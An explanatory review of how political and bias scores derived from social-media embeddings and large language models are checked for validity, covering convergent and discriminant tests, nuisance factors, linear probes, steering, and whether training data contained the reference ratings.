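For comparison, they used a left–right scale based on which outlets Spain's political parties mentioned on Twitter. The correlations with this scale were:

| Topic | Positive votes only | Positive and negative votes |
|---|---|---|
| General politics | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| The war in Ukraine | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Negative votes seem to have helped with general politics, but the comparison covered at most 40 outlets, so part of the improvement could be chance. For the war, both methods matched the left–right scale poorly. People's views on the war did not follow the usual left–right division, so the poor match doesn't mean the methods failed. Left-leaning outlets such as eldiario and Cadena SER came out as strongly opposed to Russia.

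Only the method with negative votes separated the Russian state outlet RT from independent left-wing outlets such as Público. A researcher who looked only at the correlations of 0.39 and 0.38 would have concluded that the negative votes added nothing, because the reference scale was the wrong one for this topic.

The scale also came from behaviour on another platform, so it isn't fully independent evidence about Spanish society. Candellone and colleagues therefore compared the scale with PoliticalWatch's ratings, which are based on the outlets' articles, and found a correlation of 0.96. Menéame's users lean left, which may affect how well the findings apply elsewhere.

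### Parties, outlets and stories on German Twitter

In a country with many parties, a single left–right score can hide important differences. *A political cartography of news sharing* (Gaisbauer, Pournaki and Ohme, 2025) mapped 433 German members of parliament and 1.2 million Twitter users who followed at least three of them. It used correspondence analysis, which places people close together if they follow similar politicians. It then averaged the positions of each party's politicians and compared these averages with ratings from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on a range of issues.

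The correlation with the expert ratings on the left–right scale was 0.94, but the researchers had already rotated the map so that its two axes matched those ratings as closely as possible. The comparison also used only seven party positions, counting the Christian Democrats' two sister parties separately. If seven parties were placed on a map at random, the best direction would still account for a third of the variation in the ratings on average, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.58. A correlation of 0.94 is still a good result, but it shows that the map can represent left and right, not that the method found that scale by itself.

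The researchers combined four issues for the second axis, including scepticism towards elites and the European Union. They had 32 issues to choose from, so a close match on some of them is less surprising.

The analysis also produced a dimension that had little to do with politics. Gaisbauer and colleagues left it out because it had a rank correlation of 0.79 with politicians' follower counts. It was the second most important dimension in the data, ahead of one they used in their political map, so a researcher who automatically kept the first two would have mistaken differences in follower count for a political division.

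They used the map to study who shared links to 26 German news outlets in March 2023. On the left–right axis, the newspapers Süddeutsche Zeitung, Frankfurter Allgemeine and Die Welt seemed to differ only in degree. The second axis showed a sharper division, with only Die Welt shared widely by users near the AfD, Germany's right-wing populist party.

Even a position on two axes could hide differences between an outlet's articles. Right-leaning users often shared the magazine Focus's articles about national politics, while its articles on climate and the environment were more popular with left-leaning users. Individual articles from the website NachDenkSeiten often attracted both left-wing users and AfD supporters, whereas most Focus articles appealed to one group or another.

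The map also leaves out about 40% of the shares. These came from people who followed fewer than three members of parliament, so the researchers could not place them. Such people are probably less interested in politics, and including them might make an outlet's audience look less partisan.

### Recommendations and dates

Platforms also influence what people do by recommending content. If Twitter suggests accounts that similar users follow, and people accept the suggestions, those accounts will share even more followers. An embedding learned from these follows would partly reflect the platform's recommendations, and groups of users would look more distinct than if they had chosen accounts without them.

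Waller and Anderson chose Reddit partly because it had made little use of personalised recommendations in the period they studied. Menéame shows all its users the same main page. Both sites still influence what users see by giving popular items more prominence, but everyone sees much the same ranking. To measure how recommendations affect who people follow on Twitter, researchers would need to know which follows came from suggestions, which follow lists don't record.

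The follow lists don't record when a follow began either, so the date of SocialVec's data is less clear than it seems. An account that someone followed in 2012 and then forgot about counts as much as one they followed the week before Lotan and Minkov downloaded the lists in early 2020. The users in the data had all tweeted in 2015, so anyone who joined Twitter later is missing, including during the 2016 election campaign. People who only read tweets are also missing, as are those who had closed their accounts by the time of the download.

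The scores therefore describe long-standing, active users, whose follows had built up over many years. The scores closely match Pew's 2019 poll, which suggests that relying on these users didn't distort the order of the outlets much. The match is weaker evidence that the zero point is right, or that the scores are right for new outlets these users had been slow to follow.

Newcomers to political discussion can make a platform more polarised. On Reddit, the share of political comments made in far-left or far-right communities rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016. People who made their first political comment in 2016 wrote 38% of that year's political comments but accounted for more than half of the rise in polarisation, and a sample of users from 2015 would have missed them.

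Waller and Anderson could follow these changes because they had every year's comments. But they gave each community one embedding for all 14 years, which assumes that its character stayed the same. If a community moved to the right in 2016, its score would average the periods before and after and would not show the move. Waller and Anderson expect such cases to be rare because most communities have a fixed topic.

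### Can anyone repeat the Twitter studies?

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X in 2023. Some users left for rivals such as Bluesky and Mastodon, others joined or returned, and the company restricted researchers' access to its data. Gaisbauer and colleagues, who collected tweets in April 2023, report that access has become increasingly difficult. They can share only the tweets' ID numbers, so other researchers must download the tweets again and can't recover any that have since been deleted.

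Li, Wan and colleagues started with about 1.6 billion tweet identification numbers and ended up with 543 million retweets and quote tweets. The missing two-thirds included replies, which they didn't want, and tweets that were no longer available. If one side's supporters were more likely to delete their tweets or have their accounts suspended, the remaining data would understate that side's activity.

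Lotan and Minkov have published their embeddings, so anyone can still test other anchors or compare the scores with other polls from around 2020. Retraining on new follow lists would be much harder. If the new scores matched Pew's 2025 survey poorly, it would be difficult to tell whether the method was at fault or X's users had become less like the people Pew surveys.

Researchers could narrow this down by collecting new follow lists from people in the original sample who are still on X. Comparing their old and new lists would show how the same people's follows had changed, without the effect of others joining or leaving. It would still miss the people who left, whose politics may have differed most from those of the people who stayed. Gaisbauer and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their own data, which avoids depending on the company for access. But donors would also be a selected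 group, so researchers would need to record their age, sex and politics and compare them with the population.

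## Which tests separate a social signal from an artefact?

The correlation of 0.85 between Lotan and Minkov's scores and Pew's 2019 poll is good evidence that the scores contain information about audiences' politics, but it doesn't show what else they contain. Older Americans and Southerners are more likely to vote Republican, so a score that mostly reflected an audience's age or region would also correlate to some degree with a poll about party. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where they would lead to different results.

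Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure personality. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, the correlation is all that matters. But if the tester claims that the test measures anxiety, it could instead be measuring academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if scores also rise with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, but have almost nothing to do with career aims or social class.

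### Five kinds of evidence

| Kind of validity | What the researcher checks | Example for an outlet's political score |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Agreement with an independent measure of the same thing | The score matches a poll of the outlet's users |
| Discriminant | Lack of agreement with things the score is not meant to measure | The score is almost unrelated to the outlet's number of followers |
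| Incremental | Information beyond what those other things provide | The score improves a prediction of users' party that already includes their age and region |
| Known-groups | Differences between groups that ought to differ | Outlets that call themselves conservative score further right than those that call themselves progressive |
| Predictive | A relationship with a later outcome | A score from early 2020 predicts how the outlet's users vote that November |

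The first two kinds come from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Cronbach and Meehl describe four types of validity, including predictive validity, and also recommend comparing groups. They add that a test can match group membership suspiciously well. Some churchgoers dislike the church, so a test of attitudes to the church that perfectly separated churchgoers from everyone else would probably be measuring attendance.

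Campbell and Fiske's main idea was to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. A sound measure should agree more closely with a different measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits that use its own method. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings therefore seem to reflect the method much more than courtesy itself, perhaps through a general impression of each classmate.

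Waller and Anderson's Reddit scores show why it matters to compare a score's correlation with outside data to its correlation with other scores from the same embeddings. Their partisan scores correlated at 0.39 with cities' votes and at −0.37 with their own age scores. The outside evidence about politics is therefore hardly stronger than the link with age, though this is not a proper test because the two figures cover different sets of communities.

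Researchers still use Campbell and Fiske's approach. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that modern statistical versions of the approach often fail to reach a solution, and that it can be hard to decide what counts as a trait and what as a method.

### Can an embedding identify politics by itself?

In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li and colleagues argue that the problem begins with how programs learn embeddings. They treat each document as the product of the quantity the researcher wants, *c*, and nuisance factors, *z*, such as topic and length. The program has to infer both from the documents alone.

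Suppose that *c* is politics and *z* is region, that the two are independent, and that both follow the same bell curve. The program could use *c* and *z* as the two numbers in its embedding. But it could equally well use

(*c* + *z*)/√2 and (*c* − *z*)/√2

These mixtures are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and contain enough information to reproduce the documents exactly. The first mixture correlates at 0.71 with both politics and region. Without labels, the program has no criterion for selecting the pure version over the mixtures, which are a rotation of it.

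This proof is correct, but its assumptions limit what it shows. Many real nuisance factors, such as follower counts, don't follow a bell curve. More importantly, researchers seldom use a single coordinate of the embedding as a score. They choose anchors, which brings in outside knowledge. *Word Embeddings (2020)* notes that rotating a whole set of embeddings leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. Rotation therefore can't affect Lotan and Minkov's scores, because the vectors for Trump, Obama and the outlets all rotate together.

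Stretching the vectors, however, can change their cosine similarities, and *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings (2019)* points out that training does not rule this out. Word2vec's predictions depend only on the dot products of target and context vectors, so if we double the first number in every target vector and halve it in every context vector, every prediction stays the same.

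If Trump is at (1, 0), Obama at (0, 1) and an outlet at (0.6, 0.8), the outlet's score is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. Doubling the first coordinate moves Trump to (2, 0) and the outlet to (1.2, 0.8) but leaves Obama in place. The outlet's similarities to Trump and Obama become 0.83 and 0.55, so its score is now +0.28. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces (2026)* describes the same difficulty in other models.

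Training seems to reach similar solutions each time, since Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffling the training documents changed similarities little. But the solution depends on details of the program, such as its starting values, and is not guaranteed to give politics the right weight.

Anchors have another limitation. Suppose all the embeddings have length 1 and divide neatly into a political part *c* and a remainder *z*. With *R* and *D* for the Republican and Democratic anchors, an outlet's score is

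*c*·(*c*ᴿ − *c*ᴰ) + *z*·(*z*ᴿ − *z*ᴰ)

The second term disappears if the anchors are alike in everything except politics. Any other difference between them, such as race for Obama and Trump, stays in the score. The argument is therefore a good reason to test anchor-based scores, but it doesn't prove they are wrong.

### Testing for nuisance factors

Li and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol in which researchers first define the concept, list the likely nuisance factors, and collect clear and borderline examples. They then try to keep these factors from affecting the scores, for instance by hiding names. One suggestion is to have a language model rewrite each text without the concept and subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's. This wouldn't work for SocialVec, because a follow list has no text to rewrite.

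The last stage is a set of statistical tests. For discriminant validity, the researcher tries to predict the score *Ĉ* from the nuisance factors *Z*:

*Ĉ* = α + Σ γₖ*Z*ₖ + error

For incremental validity, the researcher predicts an outside label *L*, such as a human judgement, with and without the score:

*L* = α + Σ δₖ*Z*ₖ + error

*L* = α + β*Ĉ* + Σ δₖ*Z*ₖ + error

If the nuisance factors predict the score almost perfectly, the score may be a proxy for them. If the last equation predicts *L* no better than the one before it, the score adds nothing to the prediction.

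Li and colleagues tried this on Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. Their score was the probability, calculated from a comment's embedding, that people would label the comment as expressing gratitude. Topic explained 78% of the variation in the score, while length and style explained 2%. Adding the score to the nuisance factors raised the AUC for predicting the human labels from 0.966 to 0.983. This halved the share of pairs in which a comment labelled as grateful ranked below one without that label, from 3.4% to 1.7%.

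Li and colleagues also calculated the score in eight slightly different ways, and the versions had an agreement of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Although the score was quite reliable, most of it could still be predicted from topic.

However, the 78% may overstate the problem. The measure of topic came from the words in each comment, probably including "thanks" and "thank you", which are evidence of gratitude rather than a nuisance. The score was also trained on the human labels, so the example doesn't test the claim about embeddings learned without labels. The example mainly shows how much the result depends on what the researcher counts as a nuisance.

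Few researchers run such tests. None of the 17 papers in Li and colleagues' review fully showed discriminant validity. Eleven gave partial evidence, often by balancing topics or discussing possible confusions, and six gave none. Only one paper, which measured how teachers take up what students say, passed on convergent validity. It was also the only one to pass on predictive validity, because it linked its measure to outcomes such as satisfaction with the teaching.

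These counts are somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues recommend that future reviews use independent coders and report how often the coders agree. Many of the 17 papers also introduced collections of human-labelled text, so the review is not a survey of anchor-based scores such as Lotan and Minkov's.

### An invented test for news outlets

Imagine that a researcher has scores for 200 outlets and a survey of the party leaning of each outlet's users. She chooses four nuisance factors in advance: the outlet's follower count, the share of its articles that are about politics, the share of its followers who live in the South, and their average age. Two scoring methods give these invented results:

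| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the survey | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Variation in the score explained by nuisance factors | 20% | 90% |
| Variation in the survey explained by nuisance factors | 60% | 60% |
| Variation in the survey explained by nuisance factors and score | 80% | 60% |

The two scores match the survey equally well, but Score A explains half of the variation left over after accounting for the nuisance factors (follower count, topic, region and age), while Score B explains none of it. This counts against Score B, which would probably miss even a large political difference between two outlets whose audiences are equally old and equally Southern.

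The 90% alone would not be enough to reject Score B, because age and region are related to party, so even a perfect political score would be partly predictable from them. Follower count is different, because popularity isn't part of what anyone means by an audience's politics. Here, Cronbach and Meehl suggest squaring the correlation to find the minimum share of the score's reliable variation that is unrelated to politics. If a score correlates at 0.40 with follower count, that share is at least 16%. This works only if the researcher defines the other variable as independent of politics, so it would be unfair to apply it to age.

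The sample also needs to be large. With 30 outlets, four columns of random numbers would on average explain about 14% of the variation in any score, compared with 2% for 200 outlets. Fitting the equations on some outlets and testing them on others guards against such chance fits.

### Negative controls and independent sources

A negative control is an outcome that the score should not predict. Li and colleagues recommend including one where possible, because a score that predicts something implausible probably reflects a fault in the data. The shuffled Wikipedia text used to test gender scores works on the same principle.

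A useful negative control is a variable that is unrelated to what the score is meant to measure, but that would correlate with the score if the suspected fault were present. To test whether popularity affects an outlet's political score, one could use the year the outlet joined Twitter. The year should have little to do with politics, but older accounts have had longer to gain followers, so a strong correlation would suggest that popularity affects the score. The number of letters in the outlet's name would be a poor control, because hardly any fault would make it correlate with the score.

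Researchers can also score accounts that shouldn't have a political slant, such as local offices of the US National Weather Service, which post forecasts. If offices in Republican states scored as Republican, the score could not be a measure of slant in what accounts post. It could still be a good measure of their followers' politics, since people who follow a local office presumably vote much like their neighbours.

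Agreement across independently collected sources is a stronger test than agreement between two scores from the same data. Campbell and Fiske describe a range from reliability, which is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, to validity, which is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between two embeddings learned from the same follow lists is close to the reliability end, while agreement among follow lists, links that people share on another site, and a telephone poll is much nearer the validity end.

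Separate sources can have the same flaw. Twitter and Reddit have different users, but if young people are overrepresented on both, scores from the two sites could agree and still misrepresent the population. Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure a second trait from both sources. If outlets' political scores on Twitter correlate at 0.7 with their political scores on Reddit, but also at 0.6 with their audiences' age on Reddit, most of the agreement may not be specific to politics.

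### Two objections

Li and colleagues discuss the objection that a good correlation with human judgements is enough. This objection is strongest when the user needs only a ranking. An advertiser who wants to reach Republicans doesn't care whether a score reflects politics or age, as long as it identifies Republicans. Extra tests also cost money, and with only 30 outlets their results may be too imprecise to be conclusive.

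They reply that a nuisance factor could produce the whole correlation. If young voters moved to the right, for instance, the advertiser would find that a score based on age failed, while one based on politics might still work. This reply is convincing for researchers who want to explain something or apply a score elsewhere, but less so for someone who repeatedly checks the score in the setting where they use it.

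Another objection is that large models will solve the problem because they can distinguish, for example, a text's politics from its topic. This is partly right, since a model trained on more text can represent finer distinctions, and a researcher can prompt it about politics directly. Li and colleagues answer that a perfect embedding would preserve all the information in a text, including the nuisance factors, so cosine similarity would still combine them all. Their answer is stronger for scores that compare whole embeddings than for methods that prompt a model with a specific question, although the responses to those prompts need checking too.

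### Does a score that predicts harm need this validation?

Some researchers use bias scores to predict whether a program built on the embeddings will treat people unfairly. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, they don't need to establish exactly what a score measures if it reliably predicts the unfair treatment, but bias scores often don't predict it reliably.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores for embeddings track bias in the programs built with them. They made embeddings more or less biased and built programs with each version. Some programs worked out whom a pronoun refers to, in sentences such as "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores had no consistent relationship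 with the gaps in how well the programs worked for different groups. The researchers advised developers to test their programs directly, though they still considered WEAT useful for describing bias in human writing.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two metrics had measured different biases. The WEAT word lists contrasted subjects such as maths and the arts, whereas the pronoun test was about occupations. When Katô and Miyao took WEAT's words from the pronoun test, the rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the original lists. For hate speech, even the matched lists gave correlations of only −0.23 to 0.33.

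Matching the words made the comparison fairer but the two measures less independent. Katô and Miyao had used an expanded version of the same word list to alter the embeddings, so WEAT and the pronoun test were both likely to respond to that change. *Choose Your Lenses (2022)* revisits an earlier study that had found a strong correlation between a measure of bias inside language models and biased behaviour, using the same dataset for both. When the internal measure came from a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour.

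Recent results for large language models also conflict. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often four models chose each of 40 occupations when a sentence contained a male pronoun, first from the models' word probabilities and then with multiple-choice questions. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more. But both used the same sentences and formula, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard this agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. Despite the high correlation, the average bias in the largest Llama model fell from 22% with word probabilities to 10% with multiple-choice questions.

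In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), eight models estimated the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then scored identical applications under those names. Upper-class surnames are often rare, so the study included other rare surnames as a control. All eight models rated the upper-class names higher in status than the control names, so rarity alone does not explain the difference. But the names had almost no effect on most models' decisions.

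The correlation between the two effects across models was 0.20. With only eight models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which allows for anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The decisions also varied too little between models for a high correlation to be likely. Better evidence comes from the five models whose effects on decisions were close enough to zero to pass a test for practical equivalence, including one with a very strong association between surnames and status.

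Such gaps may arise partly because tests of associations use unusually clear examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail? (2026)* reports that simple detectors of bias inside language models reached a perfect AUC of 1.0 on pairs of texts that differed only in the group mentioned, but 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

Experiments that change the internal association are more informative than correlations. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who has difficulty repaying loans. The models' decisions about credit, employment and income then became fairer in most tests. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in models' internal numbers that reflected a person's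 apparent expertise. Pushing one small model's numbers along this direction raised the share of job applicants it would hire from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 25%. The direction can therefore affect decisions, although such a large push may not resemble anything in ordinary use.

A developer who can test the finished program for unfair treatment has little need for a bias score, even a valid one. Scores are most useful before the program exists or when nobody has the data to test it. The developer then has to assume that a relationship between scores and unfair treatment found in other programs will hold in the new one, and needs to know what the score measures to judge whether that is likely.

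## Do the same checks work for large language models?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also represent people and organisations as lists of numbers. Researchers can compute bias scores from these numbers and compare the scores with votes, surveys and ratings. But the numbers for a name change with the text around it, and the model's training text may include the polls and ratings that researchers use as reference data.

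### One name, many vectors

SocialVec has a single fixed vector for Fox News. A language model starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, then passes it through a series of layers, each of which adjusts it using the preceding text. A name therefore has a different vector after each layer, and these vectors change with the prompt. Researchers call the numbers in them activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers, with 4,096 of these numbers after each layer at each position in the text.

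The choice of layer matters a great deal. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used this model's activations to predict the party of the member of Congress who wrote each of 190,491 tweets. In the first five layers, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70, not far above guessing. By layer 14, it passed 0.92.

The prompt can change how concepts relate to each other in a language model. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) built anchor scales inside the same model, making each scale by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposite words. They placed 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative scale and a good–bad scale. With no special instructions, positions on the two scales were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). When the model was prompted to respond as a liberal Democrat, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. With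 a conservative Republican persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.79.

Kozlowski and colleagues also trained word2vec on liberal and conservative texts. The differences between those two sets of embeddings correlated at 0.64, on average, with the differences between personas in eight language models, so the shifts between personas were not arbitrary. But an outlet's score could change with the persona even though the outlet had not changed, so a score means little unless the researcher reports the prompt, layer and position that produced it.

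### Training a linear probe

Researchers can build anchor scores from activations, but they more often use a linear probe, which is a regression that predicts an outside score from the activations. The steps are:

1. Choose entities with known outside scores and put each name into the same prompt.
2. Run the model and record its activations at the same point in each prompt, such as the end.
3. Set some of the entities aside.
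4. Use the others to find the weights that best predict the outside scores.
5. Predict the scores of the entities set aside, and compare the predictions with the real scores.

A common version, ridge regression, chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ (*y*ᵢ − θ·*x*ᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where *y*ᵢ is the outside score of entity *i* and *x*ᵢ is its activations. The second term discourages large weights, which often come from fitting noise.

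Step 3 is essential because there are so many activations. An ordinary regression with 128 activations and 276 politicians would explain about 47% of the variation in random scores, a correlation of 0.68, but would do no better than chance on politicians it had not seen. Setting aside whole entities is also important, because a probe trained on some of a senator's tweets and tested on others can do well by recognising the senator's favourite phrases.

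The researcher fits a probe to the reference data, so its agreement on held-out entities shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the reference scores. An anchor score uses no reference data, so its agreement also supports the researcher's choice of scale. Tam's results show how much the fitting can matter. At layer 18, the probe had an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for the difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activations. That difference still uses party labels, but it doesn't tune a weight for each activation.

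### Lawmakers, outlets and foreign parties

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) describes the best-known probe of political position and uses DW-NOMINATE scores as reference data. Political scientists calculate these scores from recorded votes in the US Congress. Like Barberá's method, which uses follows, DW-NOMINATE estimates ideal points. It chooses the positions that best reproduce the voting record, so lawmakers who usually vote together end up close to each other. Its main scale runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Positions can drift steadily over a career, which makes scores from different Congresses comparable.

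Kim and colleagues used all 552 people with scores for the 2019–2021 Congress, including the president. Their prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and supplied the opening words of the answer, "In 2019, [name] said that". They took activations from attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier in the text. Llama-2 has 1,024 heads, and each got its own probe. They trained the probes on half of the lawmakers, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. These are the rank correlations:

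| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers, best single head | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Lawmakers, average of 32 best heads | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| News outlets, same 32 heads | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

With the lawmakers' scores shuffled, the best head still reached about 0.15. That is roughly the highest value expected from 1,024 chance results, and far below the figures for the unshuffled scores.

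As with Barberá's scores, much of the match for lawmakers could come from telling the parties apart. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered lawmakers randomly within each party would have an average rank correlation of 0.75. Reaching 0.87 would also require a correlation of about 0.48 within each party, so the probes seem to capture some differences among Democrats and among Republicans.

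News outlets are a harder test because Kim and colleagues did not retrain the probes for them. They applied the weights learned from lawmakers to prompts about 400 outlets and compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score individual articles. The correlation for Llama-2 is reported as 0.80, though an appendix gives 0.77. A probe that had learned only facts about Congress would be unlikely to rank outlets this well.

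Scores learned from Congress don't always transfer to television news. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) describes a model that predicts DW-NOMINATE scores from two-word phrases in congressional speeches. Its predictions correlated at only 0.23 with human ratings of television news segments. But rating a short segment is harder than rating a whole outlet, so the comparison doesn't prove that activations work better than phrases.

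The probes were less successful outside the United States. Across 411 parties, the rank correlation between their predictions and the Manifesto Project's left–right scores was 0.53. It was 0.92 in New Zealand and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but negative in some countries. Each country has only a few parties, so the national figures are imprecise.

### What steering adds

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Steering tests for this by changing the activations while the model is writing and checking whether the text changes too. Kim and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations of each chosen head:

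*x*′ = *x* + ασθ

Here σ is the typical spread of that head's activations, and α sets the direction and strength of the push, with positive values pushing in the conservative direction. GPT-4o rated the politics of 1,134 generated short essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of ten people from across the political spectrum.

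The correlation between the strength of the push (α) and the essays' rated politics was 0.61 for Llama-2 and about 0.4 for Mistral and Vicuna, with the larger sets of attention heads. The direction that predicts lawmakers' votes therefore affects what the models write. Values of α beyond ±30 mostly produced incoherent text.

Steering can also show that a head that predicts well has little influence on the text. One head in layer 26 of Llama-2 was among the ten best at predicting lawmakers' scores (0.84), but steering the heads in layers 22 to 32 had almost no effect (−0.02), compared with 0.54 for the earlier layers. One possible reason is that a late change has few layers left to affect the text.

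Even when steering works, the direction may not represent a single political scale that the model uses for every task. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered three models on other tasks. When steered to the right, Llama-2 labelled more political statements as liberal, as if its viewpoint had moved. Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite. In simulated voting, a liberal persona nearly always chose Biden regardless of steering, and steering Llama-2's conservative persona to the right made it more likely to choose Biden.

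Tam's steering was uneven too. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise when pushed to the left and with an attack when pushed to the right, but it opposed repealing Obamacare in both cases. After Tam removed the partisan direction, some completions leaned left and others leaned right. Tam suggests that representing partisanship may take more than one direction. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a single political axis can mix several concepts.

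Steering provides evidence about how a model works, not about whether its scores are right. If a model wrongly placed a moderate newspaper on the far right, steering could still work perfectly.

### Scores from direct questions

Researchers can also get scores without looking inside a model, by asking it to compare entities. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, asked three models which of two US federal agencies people perceive as more liberal. Wu did this for all 7,503 pairs of 123 agencies, three times each. The Bradley–Terry model, often used to rank sports teams, turns such answers into a score λ for each agency:

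P(*i* chosen over *j*) = σ(λᵢ − λⱼ)

where σ is the same function as in word2vec's training. If one agency's score is 1 higher than another's, the model should choose it about 73% of the time.

Wu compared the scores with a 2014 survey in which more than 1,500 federal executives judged agencies' politics. The correlations were 0.90 for Llama 3.3, 0.82 for Phi-4 and 0.80 for Mistral Small 3. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes a similar method for European parties, in which a model is given only the names of two parties and picks the more right-wing one. The method can therefore place parties that have never voted in the same parliament.

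Results for news outlets are mixed. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) gave five models only an outlet's web address and asked whether the outlet was left, centre or right. The best model matched 87% of the labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the worst matched 54%. Always answering "centre" would have matched 43%.

### Did the training text contain the answers?

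SocialVec is trained on follow lists, which contain no polls, so its agreement with Pew can't come from Pew's reports. Language models lack this safeguard because their training text probably includes DW-NOMINATE scores, media ratings and articles that repeat them. A model could match Media Bias/Fact Check by reproducing its published labels. The transfer from lawmakers to outlets doesn't rule this out, because a model could have learned from published descriptions that a senator and a newspaper are both "conservative".

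One test uses little-known entities. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) repeated Kim and colleagues' method with newer models and with 695 members of the European Parliament, whose reference scores also came from recorded votes. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head in each model.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
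| US Congress, 1999–2001 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| US Congress, 2019–2021, name-only task | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The probes did much worse for the European Parliament. They did well for the US Congress of the same period, so the age of the data can't explain the difference. Nourji suggests that English-language training text mentions most European members less often, but the European left–right scale may also differ from the American one. Mujahid and colleagues likewise found that their method worked better for popular and American outlets.

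These results are consistent with either recall of published labels or inference, because a model also needs some training text about an entity to infer anything about it. A better test would use entities that appear in a published table of ratings but hardly anywhere else. If a model scored them accurately, it would probably be recalling the table.

The last row of Nourji's table comes from a different test, in which the prompt didn't mention politics and only asked the model to reverse the letters of each lawmaker's name. The correlations of 0.68 to 0.77 show that a name alone activates a lot of political information. Recognising each lawmaker's party may be enough to explain them, since perfect knowledge of party would give a correlation of 0.75.

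The opposite test would keep a politician's record and replace the name with an invented one. If the score stayed about the same, it would come from the record rather than from what the model had learned about the person. Nourji recommends a related control, using the names of people who aren't politicians.

Researchers can also test models on events that happened after the training text was collected. Kim and colleagues had Llama-2 write about two such events, a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike, and supplied the facts in the prompt. Steering still worked, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47. There were only 21 essays for each event, so the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is wide, from about 0.06 to 0.75. The test shows that steering can extend to new subjects, but it doesn't show that the models scored lawmakers without recalling their published positions.

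Wu's agency scores also predicted which agencies would have layoffs under the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025, even after Wu controlled for each agency's budget and staff. The layoffs happened after the models' release, so the models could not have memorised them. But earlier research had found that the 2014 survey also predicted the layoffs, so a model that had only memorised the survey would have passed the same test.

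New polls have the same weakness, because outlets' audiences usually change slowly. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.95 with an old poll and at 0.86 with a new one, and the two polls correlate at 0.90. The correlation between the scores and the new poll, holding the old poll constant, is

(0.86 − 0.95 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.04

Nearly all of the apparent success would come from the old poll. The model would need to use text written before the new poll to predict which outlets' audiences had changed.

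Some results are evidence against simple copying. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) compared a model's scores for US senators with how people perceived the senators' politics. Adding the model's scores to DW-NOMINATE significantly improved predictions of those perceptions, while adding DW-NOMINATE to the model's scores did not. The model was therefore not just reproducing DW-NOMINATE, although it could have drawn on other published judgements.

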